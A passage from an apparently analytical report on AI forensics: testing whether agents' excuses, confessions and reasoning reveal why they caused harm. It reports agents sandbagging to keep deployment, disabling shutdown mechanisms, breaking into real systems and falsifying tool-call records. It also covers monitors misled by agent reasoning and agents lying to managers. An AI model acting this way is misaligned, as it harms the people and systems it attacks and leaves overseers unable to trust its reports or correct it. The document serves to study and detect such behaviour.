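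Barak and colleagues explain this by arguing that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, tricking the judge has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead admit to cheating and point to the line where it did so. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. Deliberate cheating should be especially easy to confess, because the model can supply the evidence.

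This argument is good for admissions of what happened, but much weaker for the reasons an agent gives. A judge can find the line in a transcript where the agent cheated, but it usually can't find evidence to distinguish "I deleted the table to hide my earlier error" from "I took it for the test copy". If both explanations look equally plausible, the judge will reward them equally, and training won't push the model towards the true one.

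### What the missed confessions have in common

OpenAI examined cases where its model failed to confess and found that almost all involved genuine confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model is more likely to fail to confess when it made a mistake out of confusion than when it misbehaved intentionally.

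Silence from such a model could therefore suggest an accident. In an invented example, it stays silent after 2% of the harms it sought and 20% of those it caused by accident. If the probability that a harm was sought was 10% beforehand, silence lowers it to about 1%. For a model like o1, which denied almost every covert act, silence could raise the probability. Measuring these rates also requires a judgement about intent, because somebody has to decide which of the model's failures were "confused".

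A confession can also describe the act accurately but leave out its purpose. One of OpenAI's tests concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, so it may give wrong answers to stay below that limit. (Researchers still dispute why OpenAI's o3 did this in a similar test.) After confession training, the model seemed to do worse on this test. The researchers read the missed cases and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

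The same thing happens in OpenAI's published example of the chef's letter. OpenAI says the model added the false word counts to trick the grader. The confession, which OpenAI paraphrases, mentions the counts but says that the model "made an attempt but failed" to meet them. Someone who read only the confession would learn that the counts were wrong but might think the model had miscounted.

### How far the training can be trusted

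Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. When a model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often named the misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure whether any had occurred. This is useful, but it may reflect more thorough checking rather than greater honesty. OpenAI designed its tests to induce misbehaviour in the answer, but a test of honesty would also need a model inclined to lie in the confession.

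OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little computation and data. The report's fixed form is another limit, since Barak and colleagues expect models to answer only the questions they are asked. The PocketOS agent's ordinary admission left out its search for an access token. A trained confession might have left out the search too if the model hadn't listed "use only the credentials provided" among its instructions.

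It is harder to get an honest confession from an agent that has something to lose by confessing. During training, the model isn't penalized for anything it admits. After a real incident, a company that reads "I deleted the logs so that you wouldn't replace me" will probably replace the agent. If the agent wants to avoid being replaced, it has a reason to lie that the training reward doesn't remove. Confession training may make honesty a strong enough habit that the agent confesses anyway, but OpenAI's results don't show this.

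### Testing honesty under pressure to hide

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to be honest about its own answers, using 385 school-level questions. The model answered each question twice, once correctly and once falsely, and each time then said truthfully whether its answer was right. The researchers then tested it on jobs with a hidden objective, such as planning a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

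The ordinary model never admitted to a hidden objective, while the trained model almost always did. When there was nothing to admit, the trained model made a false admission in at most 1% of cases. It still carried out the hidden objectives about as often as before. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) note that the method also leads the model to make more factual mistakes on similar questions.

These admissions are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. The hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could report it by reading them. A model can't do that with a goal it picked up in training, because that goal isn't written in its context. The trained model reported its objective whether or not it had achieved it, so its admission doesn't show that the objective caused a particular harm.

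Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to report covert misbehaviour as it happened, by calling a tool named `report_scheming()` (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, March 2026). For GPT-4.1, the share of runs in which a covert attack succeeded without detection fell from 56% to 6%. The researchers had ordered the misbehaviour in all the training examples, but agents also reported misbehaviour that no one had ordered. In one scenario, an agent sent confidential information to a competitor on its own initiative and reported itself.

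An agent's unprompted report of its own act is better evidence that the act was deliberate than an apology written after a complaint, because nobody has yet suggested a fault to the agent. The absence of a report shows less, because an agent may not report a harmful act that it regards as legitimate. The agents reported themselves less often when their instructions described the covert task as routine work.

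In October 2026, Onyame and colleagues used the insider-trading scenario to test honesty training whose examples had nothing to do with trading. The share of single-agent runs in which the model traded on the tip and lied to the end fell from 31% to 16%. In a further stage, a small honest model guided the training of another, often larger, model, and the share fell to 6%.

Part of that improvement came from agents that no longer made the trade. After the first stage of training, 24% of single agents still traded, and about two-thirds of those lied throughout, compared with 88% before. In teams, the proportion fell only from 91% to about 81%. A manager who questioned an agent that had traded would still usually have heard a lie.

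## How can "I misread the instruction" or "I panicked" be tested?

An investigator can use a counterfactual test to check an excuse without trusting the agent that gave it. Each excuse names a cause, so the investigator can change that cause, rerun the agent from the saved session and count how often it still causes the harm.

| What the agent says | Change before rerunning | If the excuse is right | Result that counts against it |
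|---|---|---|---|
| "I misread the instruction" | Reword the instruction so that it has only one reading | The harm nearly stops | The agent repeats the rule correctly and does the harm about as often |
| "I didn't know it was live data" | State that the data is live, just before the agent acts | The harm nearly stops | The agent acknowledges this and deletes the data anyway |
| "I thought I was allowed" | State that nobody has given permission | The harm nearly stops | The agent carries on |
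| "I panicked" | Replace the alarming result with an ordinary one, or remove the deadline | The harm becomes much rarer | The agent deletes the data just as often when nothing is wrong |
| "I wasn't trying to achieve anything by it" | Make the harm useless for the suspected goal | The harm happens about as often | The harm stops once it gains the agent nothing |

The bottom row applies the definition of sought harm directly. Suppose an agent deleted an error log, and the investigator suspects it was hiding a failed job. She can rerun the job with a message saying the manager already has a copy of the log. An agent that wanted to hide the failure should leave the log alone, while one that thought it was a temporary file should still delete it.

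The other rows are more informative when the harm continues than when it stops. A clearer rule is also harder to ignore, so an agent that deliberately broke a vague rule that left some room for argument might obey the clear one. If the harm stops, both the excuse and deliberate disobedience are still possible.

"I panicked" is the hardest of these explanations to test fairly, because words about pressure can change a model's choices by themselves. In pilot tests for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), 13 models all preferred three candies later to one now, but all switched when told that they were under pressure and did not want to wait. Telling a model that it doesn't want to wait is close to telling it which answer to give. A test of the Replit agent's excuse should therefore not mention feelings and should vary only whether the database queries come back empty. If the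 agent deletes data only after empty results, those results contributed to the deletion, whether or not "panic" is a good name for their effect.

### Two excuses from real break-ins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such tests on the break-ins mentioned earlier, in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The researchers cut each transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model could see, and let it continue from there many times.

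During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

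If a false belief explained this, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped the model. The researchers added such evidence, including genuine-looking certificate details, just before the model committed to the upload. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, the same as before.

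A more explicit edit worked better. When a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model's conduct did depend on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. "I thought it was a simulation" is therefore a poor excuse for what the model did when it had only ordinary evidence.

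Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. When the researchers paused the attack and asked, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. The researchers could therefore test separately whether the model didn't know the company was real and whether it thought it had permission.

| Edit to the transcript | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
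|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

These results support "I thought I was allowed" as a cause, but they don't make it a good excuse, because the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

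The closest thing to a test of pressure involved an unreleased research model. Its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, and the model searched for it on the public internet. The researchers rewrote the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they resumed the run from the point where the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. Having no way out had apparently contributed to the break-in, though the model never said that it had panicked.

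The position of an edit also matters. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of continuations if the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. An investigator who puts a clarification too far back in the context could wrongly conclude that the agent understood it and didn't care.

### Practising on behaviour with unknown causes

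In *Model Incrimination*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) set out to develop methods for investigating why a model acted as it did. They built six agentic environments, simulated jobs in which models do something alarming. For each one, they read the model's chain of thought for possible causes, then tested those causes by changing the prompt or the environment. (How far the chain of thought can be trusted is a separate problem.) They had no independent record of the true cause, so they relied on agreement between different kinds of experiment.

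The table gives verdicts from the paper and the team's blog posts, including *Why did my model do that*.

| Behaviour | What the changes showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, editing a request for funding, warned investors in 65% of runs that the company's main client used its product for surveillance | Removing the human rights content cut this to 35%; addressing the email to landlords cut it to 11% | Mainly ethical concern, plus a wish to protect readers with money at stake |
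| DeepSeek R1 hid the fact that an earlier copy of itself had rigged a test, in 46.9% of runs | The rate fell to 7.4% when a whistleblowing employee had rigged it instead | A tendency to stay consistent with its earlier self |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, asked to find a secret number from unreliable hints, read the file containing it in 76.8% of runs | Cheating depended on how much it reasoned about the test itself in its opening paragraphs | An early, partly random turn towards cheating, which it justified afterwards |
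| DeepSeek R1 did badly on purpose in a maths test after reading that a high score would stop its deployment | The behaviour largely vanished when edits made clear that this wasn't an instruction | Confusion about what the user wanted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking used a forbidden workaround instead of fixing old errors, as described earlier | It used the workaround less often as the number of errors fell | A real preference for less work, with no good evidence that it knew the user would object |

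The paper also concludes that frontier models cheat strategically to earn a reward, while weaker models' cheating is not strategic. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompting rarely stopped it. Most of the cheating disappeared when the model had a human opponent.

The workaround case is a good example of how to test "I misread the instruction". If Kimi had thought it wasn't supposed to fix the old errors, the number of errors shouldn't have mattered much. The researchers also described the job to Kimi without asking it to do the work, and asked what should be done. It never recommended leaving the errors, so it could interpret the instruction correctly, at least in that setting.

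The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew it was doing wrong by letting it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. They expected a model with something to hide to choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi didn't. They treat this as weak evidence of innocence, because Kimi might have found the choice confusing, realised it was being tested, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

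Besides asking the models for their reasons, the researchers tested those reasons by rerunning the cases with details changed. In the funding case, they asked Kimi K2.5 to give a reason for each edit. It cited investor protection and legal compliance almost every time, and ethical concerns 84% of the time. But removing the ethical problem reduced the warnings by 30 percentage points, compared with 11 for removing the risk to investors and 9 for adding an assurance that everything was lawful. Kimi's explanations therefore gave too much weight to investor protection and legal compliance, which sounded like duties.

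The model's answers were more accurate when it had to rank five motives. It put human rights first, which agreed with the reruns. An investigator might therefore learn more by asking an agent to rank possible causes than by asking it to list them, although this evidence comes from one model and the researchers had supplied the options.

Kimi K2 Thinking's answers about the secret number were less useful. When asked about its own run, it called reading the file legitimate in 80% of answers, but it never did so when the researchers presented the run from an outsider's point of view. If the model had said "I thought that was allowed", this would have been poor evidence of what it considered allowed for anyone else.

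### Does a clearer instruction prove confusion?

In July 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, reported that some models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that month that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the resistance, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the instructions said that the shutdown took priority.

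That is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, because the clarification would not have weakened such a drive. But the act was still not accidental, since the models disabled the mechanism in order to finish their work, much as the coffee-fetching robot in Ward and colleagues' example resists being switched off. The models misunderstood what the user wanted most, and "I misread the instruction" would have been a fair description of that mistake but not of the sabotage.

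The same explanation was harder to support for OpenAI's o3. In the maths test from the table, a document set the same 50% limit as in the sandbagging test and added that a model scoring above it would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. R1's reasoning often treated this as a hint that the user wanted a low score. The forensics team removed the hint in two ways. One set of edits deleted a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the consequences as a note for developers and made the document longer. The other moved the consequences into a changelog, with a note that the developers had meant to hide them from the model but that they still applied. Neither version included an instruction for the model to do its best.

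The edits largely eliminated underperformance in R1, and they also worked on o3. *Why did my model do that* originally concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the underperformance in both models.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research objected to the explanation that o3 was merely taking surprising documents as instructions to fail. In an earlier study by Apollo and OpenAI, o3 had underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it had other consequences. Schoen argued that if the explanation were right, those other consequences should have had the same effect. One of the forensics researchers replied that the prompt mentioned deployment, so only a threat to deployment would contradict it and cause confusion.

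Schoen then supplied results for prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs of each version. On many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed when its deployment or knowledge was at stake, but it did not underperform significantly on any of them under the control consequences. The researcher accepted that this answered his point.

Schoen's broader objection applies to every test in this section. He argued that investigators can almost always find some combination of changes that makes a misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the model was confused. He also warned that reasoning models often talk themselves into believing that the user wanted the misconduct. Investigators who accept confusion as an explanation too easily would then excuse models that had talked themselves into it.

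The forensics team replied that they hadn't searched through dozens of changes for one that worked. They had ruled out telling the model not to underperform, designed the edits to remove confusion in R1, and then applied them unchanged to o3. This answers the charge of searching well, but the claim that the edits removed only confusion is less convincing. Lengthening the document and placing the threat inside a log of changes may also make the threat less prominent, and a model that cared about being deployed might respond to that too.

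The two sides' tests correspond to different rows of the first table. The forensics team clarified the instruction, while Apollo changed what a low score would achieve. Apollo's test bears more directly on whether o3 sought the result, and it suggests that confusion wasn't the whole cause. The researcher withdrew the strong wording about o3 but kept the verdict on R1. Schoen claims only that a wish to be deployed or keep its abilities explains some of o3's behaviour.

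### What one test result is worth

In the earlier invented example, the excuse "I misread the instruction" lowered the probability that the agent had sought the harm from 10% to about 9%. Suppose the investigator rewords the instruction so that it can't be misread, and the agent still deletes the orders table in most reruns. Suppose also that, among agents that gave the excuse, this result occurs in 70% of cases where the agent sought the harm and 5% of cases where the harm was accidental.

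In that example, the excuse followed 80 sought harms and 810 accidents. The new result would appear in 56 of the 80 and in about 40 of the 810:

56 / (56 + 40.5) ≈ 0.58

The rerun is far more informative than the agent's excuse. The probability that the agent sought the harm rises from 9% to about 58% if the deletions continue, and falls to about 3% if they stop.

The 5% figure may be too low. In the maths test, the forensics team also told R1 that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, and in many of these it mentioned the new sentence in its reasoning but gave more weight to the document's warning. If clarifications failed that often in accidental cases, about 284 of the 810 would show the same result, and the probability would reach only about 16%. An investigator should therefore try more than one clarification before treating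 continued harm as evidence of intent.

### When the harm protects a goal

An investigator who suspects a goal may want to know how strongly it drives the harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful acts, making 252 conflicts in which the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm.

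They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. A simple rule then predicted its choices:

preference for harm ≈ a + b × importance of goal − c × severity of harm

The rule explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. The model was therefore more willing to do the same harm when more was at stake for its goal, as one would expect if the harm served that goal. An investigator can test for this pattern by making an agent's suspected goal more or less important and checking whether the agent becomes more or less likely to do the harm. The study included no conflicts in which the harm gained nothing, so it can't show whether the harm would stop in that case. It also covered only one model.

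Its other results show that the way a rerun is staged can change how often the model chooses harm. When a short story laid out the facts, the model chose harm in 47.8% of free-text answers but in 73.8% when it had to answer with a tool call. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45.3% when the prompt stated that the harmful act was the only way to save the goal, but 2.8% when the model had to find the relevant messages and work this out itself.

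The last figure looks like restraint but mostly isn't. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two parts:

P(harm) = P(reaches a decision) × P(harm | reaches a decision)

In the mailbox runs, 84% never reached either the harmful act or a refusal. Of the remaining 16%, roughly a sixth ended in harm. If an agent stops deleting data after an investigator clarifies its instructions, the investigator should therefore check that the agent still reached the point where it could have deleted something. If it didn't, the rerun hasn't tested the excuse.

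### Slips, habits and turning points

Rerunning an episode unchanged can show whether an error was a slip or a habit. "I made a slip" is a reasonable description if an agent names the wrong table in one run out of 200, but if it picks the same wrong table in most runs, something in the situation or the model is causing the error. In all four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's incident, the model mistook the same real company for the target, so a random slip is unlikely.

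A repeated error can still be honest. A badly named database, for example, could mislead a careful agent every time. Repetition shows that the cause is stable, but the investigator has to change the database's name to find out whether the name was the cause.

Rerunning an episode from successive points can also show when the harm became likely. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs of the secret-number task. When the forensics team took the opening paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and let the model continue from there, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. Most of the rise in the likelihood of cheating therefore came in that paragraph, before the model had made any guesses. If the model had later blamed the unreliable hints it received, this test would have shown that cheating was already likely before the hints arrived.

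Rerunning estimates the policy, but under one assumption it also gives a probability for the single act. Suppose an agent deletes data in 40% of reruns with an alarming error message and 10% without it (invented figures). If the message never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened, the share of deletions that depended on it is

(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75

"The error set me off" would then have a 75% chance of being true of any one deletion made after the agent saw the message, but we can't tell from the reruns which deletions it is false for. The shares for different causes can also add up to more than 100%, because a deletion may need both the error message and a missing warning, and would then count fully towards each.

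### Where reruns can mislead

An agent's situation is often hard to rebuild. The investigator needs the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and even these aren't enough if the agent used live outside services. Anthropic had another Claude model invent outside systems' replies, and acknowledges that this may have led to unrepresentative behaviour. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that earlier work on investigating agents identified the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Rerunning the agent many times can measure that randomness, but it can't recover what happened in the original run if nobody kept the log.

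Changing a factor that matters can also have little or no visible effect when other reasons remain. Moving the company in the funding case from Myanmar to Sweden reduced Kimi K2.5's warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several stronger reasons to warn investors, the same move reduced them from 19% to 3%. Similarly, if an agent had several reasons to delete a table, removing the one it named might change little even if it had told the truth.

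Some changes to a prompt have effects the investigator didn't intend. When the forensics team presented the secret-number task as a casual game, to see whether the pressure of a formal test mattered, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also led Kimi to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so removing the pressure alone may have reduced cheating even more. An investigator who tests "I panicked" by removing a deadline could have the same problem, because the agent may also infer that the job doesn't matter.

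Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception and similar failures overinterpret models' behaviour, partly because they run too few causal tests of this kind. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a companion to the forensics work, warns that test environments can be contrived in many ways, and a contrived environment can give the model a motive it wouldn't have had in real use.

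A model may also recognise the rerun as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute test in which it pressured a software maintainer. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models realised they were being evaluated.

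The problem is worst for the excuse that Mythos 5 gave, because a simulated rerun can't show what an agent would do if it wrongly believed that it was in a simulation. Anthropic rebuilt the break-in as a fully simulated exercise, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and this time it was right.

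## Is the reasoning an agent wrote at the time better evidence?

An investigator can't always rerun an incident, because the company may have withdrawn the model or the outside systems it attacked may have changed. But the agent's chain of thought often survives, and it has two advantages over an explanation written afterwards. The agent wrote it before anyone complained, so it isn't a reply to an accusation. It may also have helped cause the act, because a model reads its own earlier reasoning when it chooses the next command.

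Anthropic measured this effect in the unreleased research model that broke into an outside system during a security exercise. Near the end of the run, the model recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking. The researchers replayed that moment many times, sometimes writing the start of the model's reasoning themselves. When they wrote that the environment was real, the model always backed off within ten turns. It never backed off when they wrote that the environment was simulated, and it backed off in only 5.5% of replays when they wrote nothing.

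Reasoning written before an act can still be a justification for a choice the model has already made, as Kimi K2 Thinking's arguments for cheating seem to have been. The text can also leave out what influenced the choice.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with a feature that pushed them towards a wrong answer, such as sample questions whose right answer was always (A). These features cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models reasoned step by step to the wrong answers, but only 1 of the 426 explanations the researchers checked mentioned the feature.

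Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, did better but still left out most such influences. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2%. As of 2026, Anthropic warns that models still don't always write down everything they are thinking, and cites evaluations from Claude Mythos 5's system card as evidence.

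These results don't transfer directly to an agent that spends hours breaking into a company. A model can follow a hint in a quiz without writing about it, but an attack that takes hundreds of commands is harder to carry out without writing down the plan, because the agent needs the text to keep track of what it has tried. The agent's reasoning is therefore likely to include the plan, but it may not reveal a bias in how the agent reads its evidence, since the agent can act on that bias without writing about it.

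Claude Mythos 5, which kept calling the internet simulated as it prepared its malicious package, seems to have had such a bias. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said that 79% probably did. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. It treated results as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions and didn't address the question after the rest. Nobody had asked the model to judge each result during the run, which explains some of the gap, but not why it treated so many results as simulated.

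The researchers also paused the transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, when the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. An investigator who read only the reasoning just before the upload would therefore find a model convinced it was in a simulation. Its reasoning when it adopted the plan is better evidence of whether it knew the risk.

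### Establishing a motive for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

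In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, but about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident. They therefore could not question the model, rerun it with a suspected cause changed, or examine its activations.

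They did have about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. To study motive, they took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had AI analysts label every reason each agent expressed.

| Reason expressed for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
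| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI analysts also judged each agent's main motive. For about 60% of agents, it was to understand or reach the scorer, the program that would mark their work. For about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

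The labels alone are weak evidence for this, since 89 of the 100 agents also showed interest in solutions or records, and the investigators had no time to check the labelling closely. Stronger evidence is that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal it. They didn't submit the calculated flags because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Attacking another company to study the scorer makes much more sense for an agent with that false belief than for one that only lacked the answer.

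The agents broke into Hugging Face as a means to a goal, so under this report's definition they intended the break-in, even though they were mistaken about the scorer. One leading agent seemed to lose interest once its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and the target programs. This is consistent with the attack mattering to it only as a means, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

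The reasoning also makes it unlikely that the agents thought they were allowed to attack. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged doing something unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that had misread its instructions would rarely write this, so it is strong evidence against a misreading. The same words in an apology would be much weaker evidence, because a model might write them after any complaint.

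A few agents acted on such doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did.

Some causes would not appear in the reasoning. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Their conclusion about motive therefore applies to this episode and leaves open most of the question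 about the models' policy.

### When the agents altered the record

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, so the record of what the agent did was wrong in places. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They know their search missed some, and they can't rule out subtler changes. In the reasoning they read, agents always discussed falsifying records as a way to fool the automated scorer, not people.

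Logs usually deserve more trust than anything an agent writes, but only if the agent can't change them. Here, the agents falsified records of their actions, but a search found none trying to shape their reasoning to fool the scorer. Where the records and the reasoning conflict in these transcripts, the reasoning may be more reliable. The search isn't conclusive, because successfully disguised reasoning would be hard to detect. The agents' messages are another useful check, since the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample of 100 to the agent that wrote them.

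Some records were also missing. OpenAI first supplied roughly 285 transcripts, which it later estimated contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators got a nearly complete set on their third visit, though most transcripts still lacked a little activity. Readers of the published report see less of the original reasoning, because OpenAI allowed no more than thirty raw excerpts. The investigators paraphrased the rest and marked the parts they weren't sure they understood.

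The agents' clipped style was hard to follow even with the originals. For most of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

### AI analysts that take the agent's side

No one could have read all this text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and some of their work was wrong. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

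A less obvious problem was that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too alarming, because other agents had approved the change.

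Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. It also weakens their conclusion about motive, because an analyst that shares an agent's viewpoint will tend to report the agent's stated reason as its real one. The labels therefore show what the agents wrote but do little to test whether it was true. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

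Anthropic measured a similar effect by running one of its monitors, an AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. With the agent's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

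Removing the reasoning can also make harm harder to detect. The same monitor caught the research model's break-in mainly because the model's reasoning identified the harm, which was hard to see from the commands alone. An investigator who uses AI analysts could have one group read the full transcript and another read only the actions. If the group that reads the reasoning takes a milder view, a person should check whether the reasoning contains new facts or only an argument.

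### What the activations add

A model's activations offer a check on its reasoning that doesn't rely on what the model writes. Anthropic applied two tools to the Mythos 5 transcript. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph describing what they represent. The other measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

In its reasoning at 234 actions, the model explicitly described the environment as simulated. At 44 of these actions, or 19%, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. At one point, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one as having loaded. With the other tool, the researchers found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing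 the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

These figures are consistent with hidden doubt but don't establish it. The autoencoder's descriptions can include things that aren't in the activations. Anthropic also doesn't give a figure for how often the autoencoder outputs "real" when a model is in an actual simulation, which is needed to interpret the 19%. And a model reading a genuine payment page may represent "real payment page" because of the page's content, while still concluding that the page is a copy.

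The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the models' later answers. They asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on anyway in 210 of those, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Using the autoencoder, the researchers found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers, and none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison used only the 15 remaining answers, it is weak, because at the same rate one would expect fewer than one sign among them.

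Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5's activations inconclusive on its own. Its researchers say they trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. That experience may make their interpretations more reliable, but it doesn't make what the model wrote more truthful. Mythos 5's answers changed with the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and 27% when told that no operator would read its reply. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

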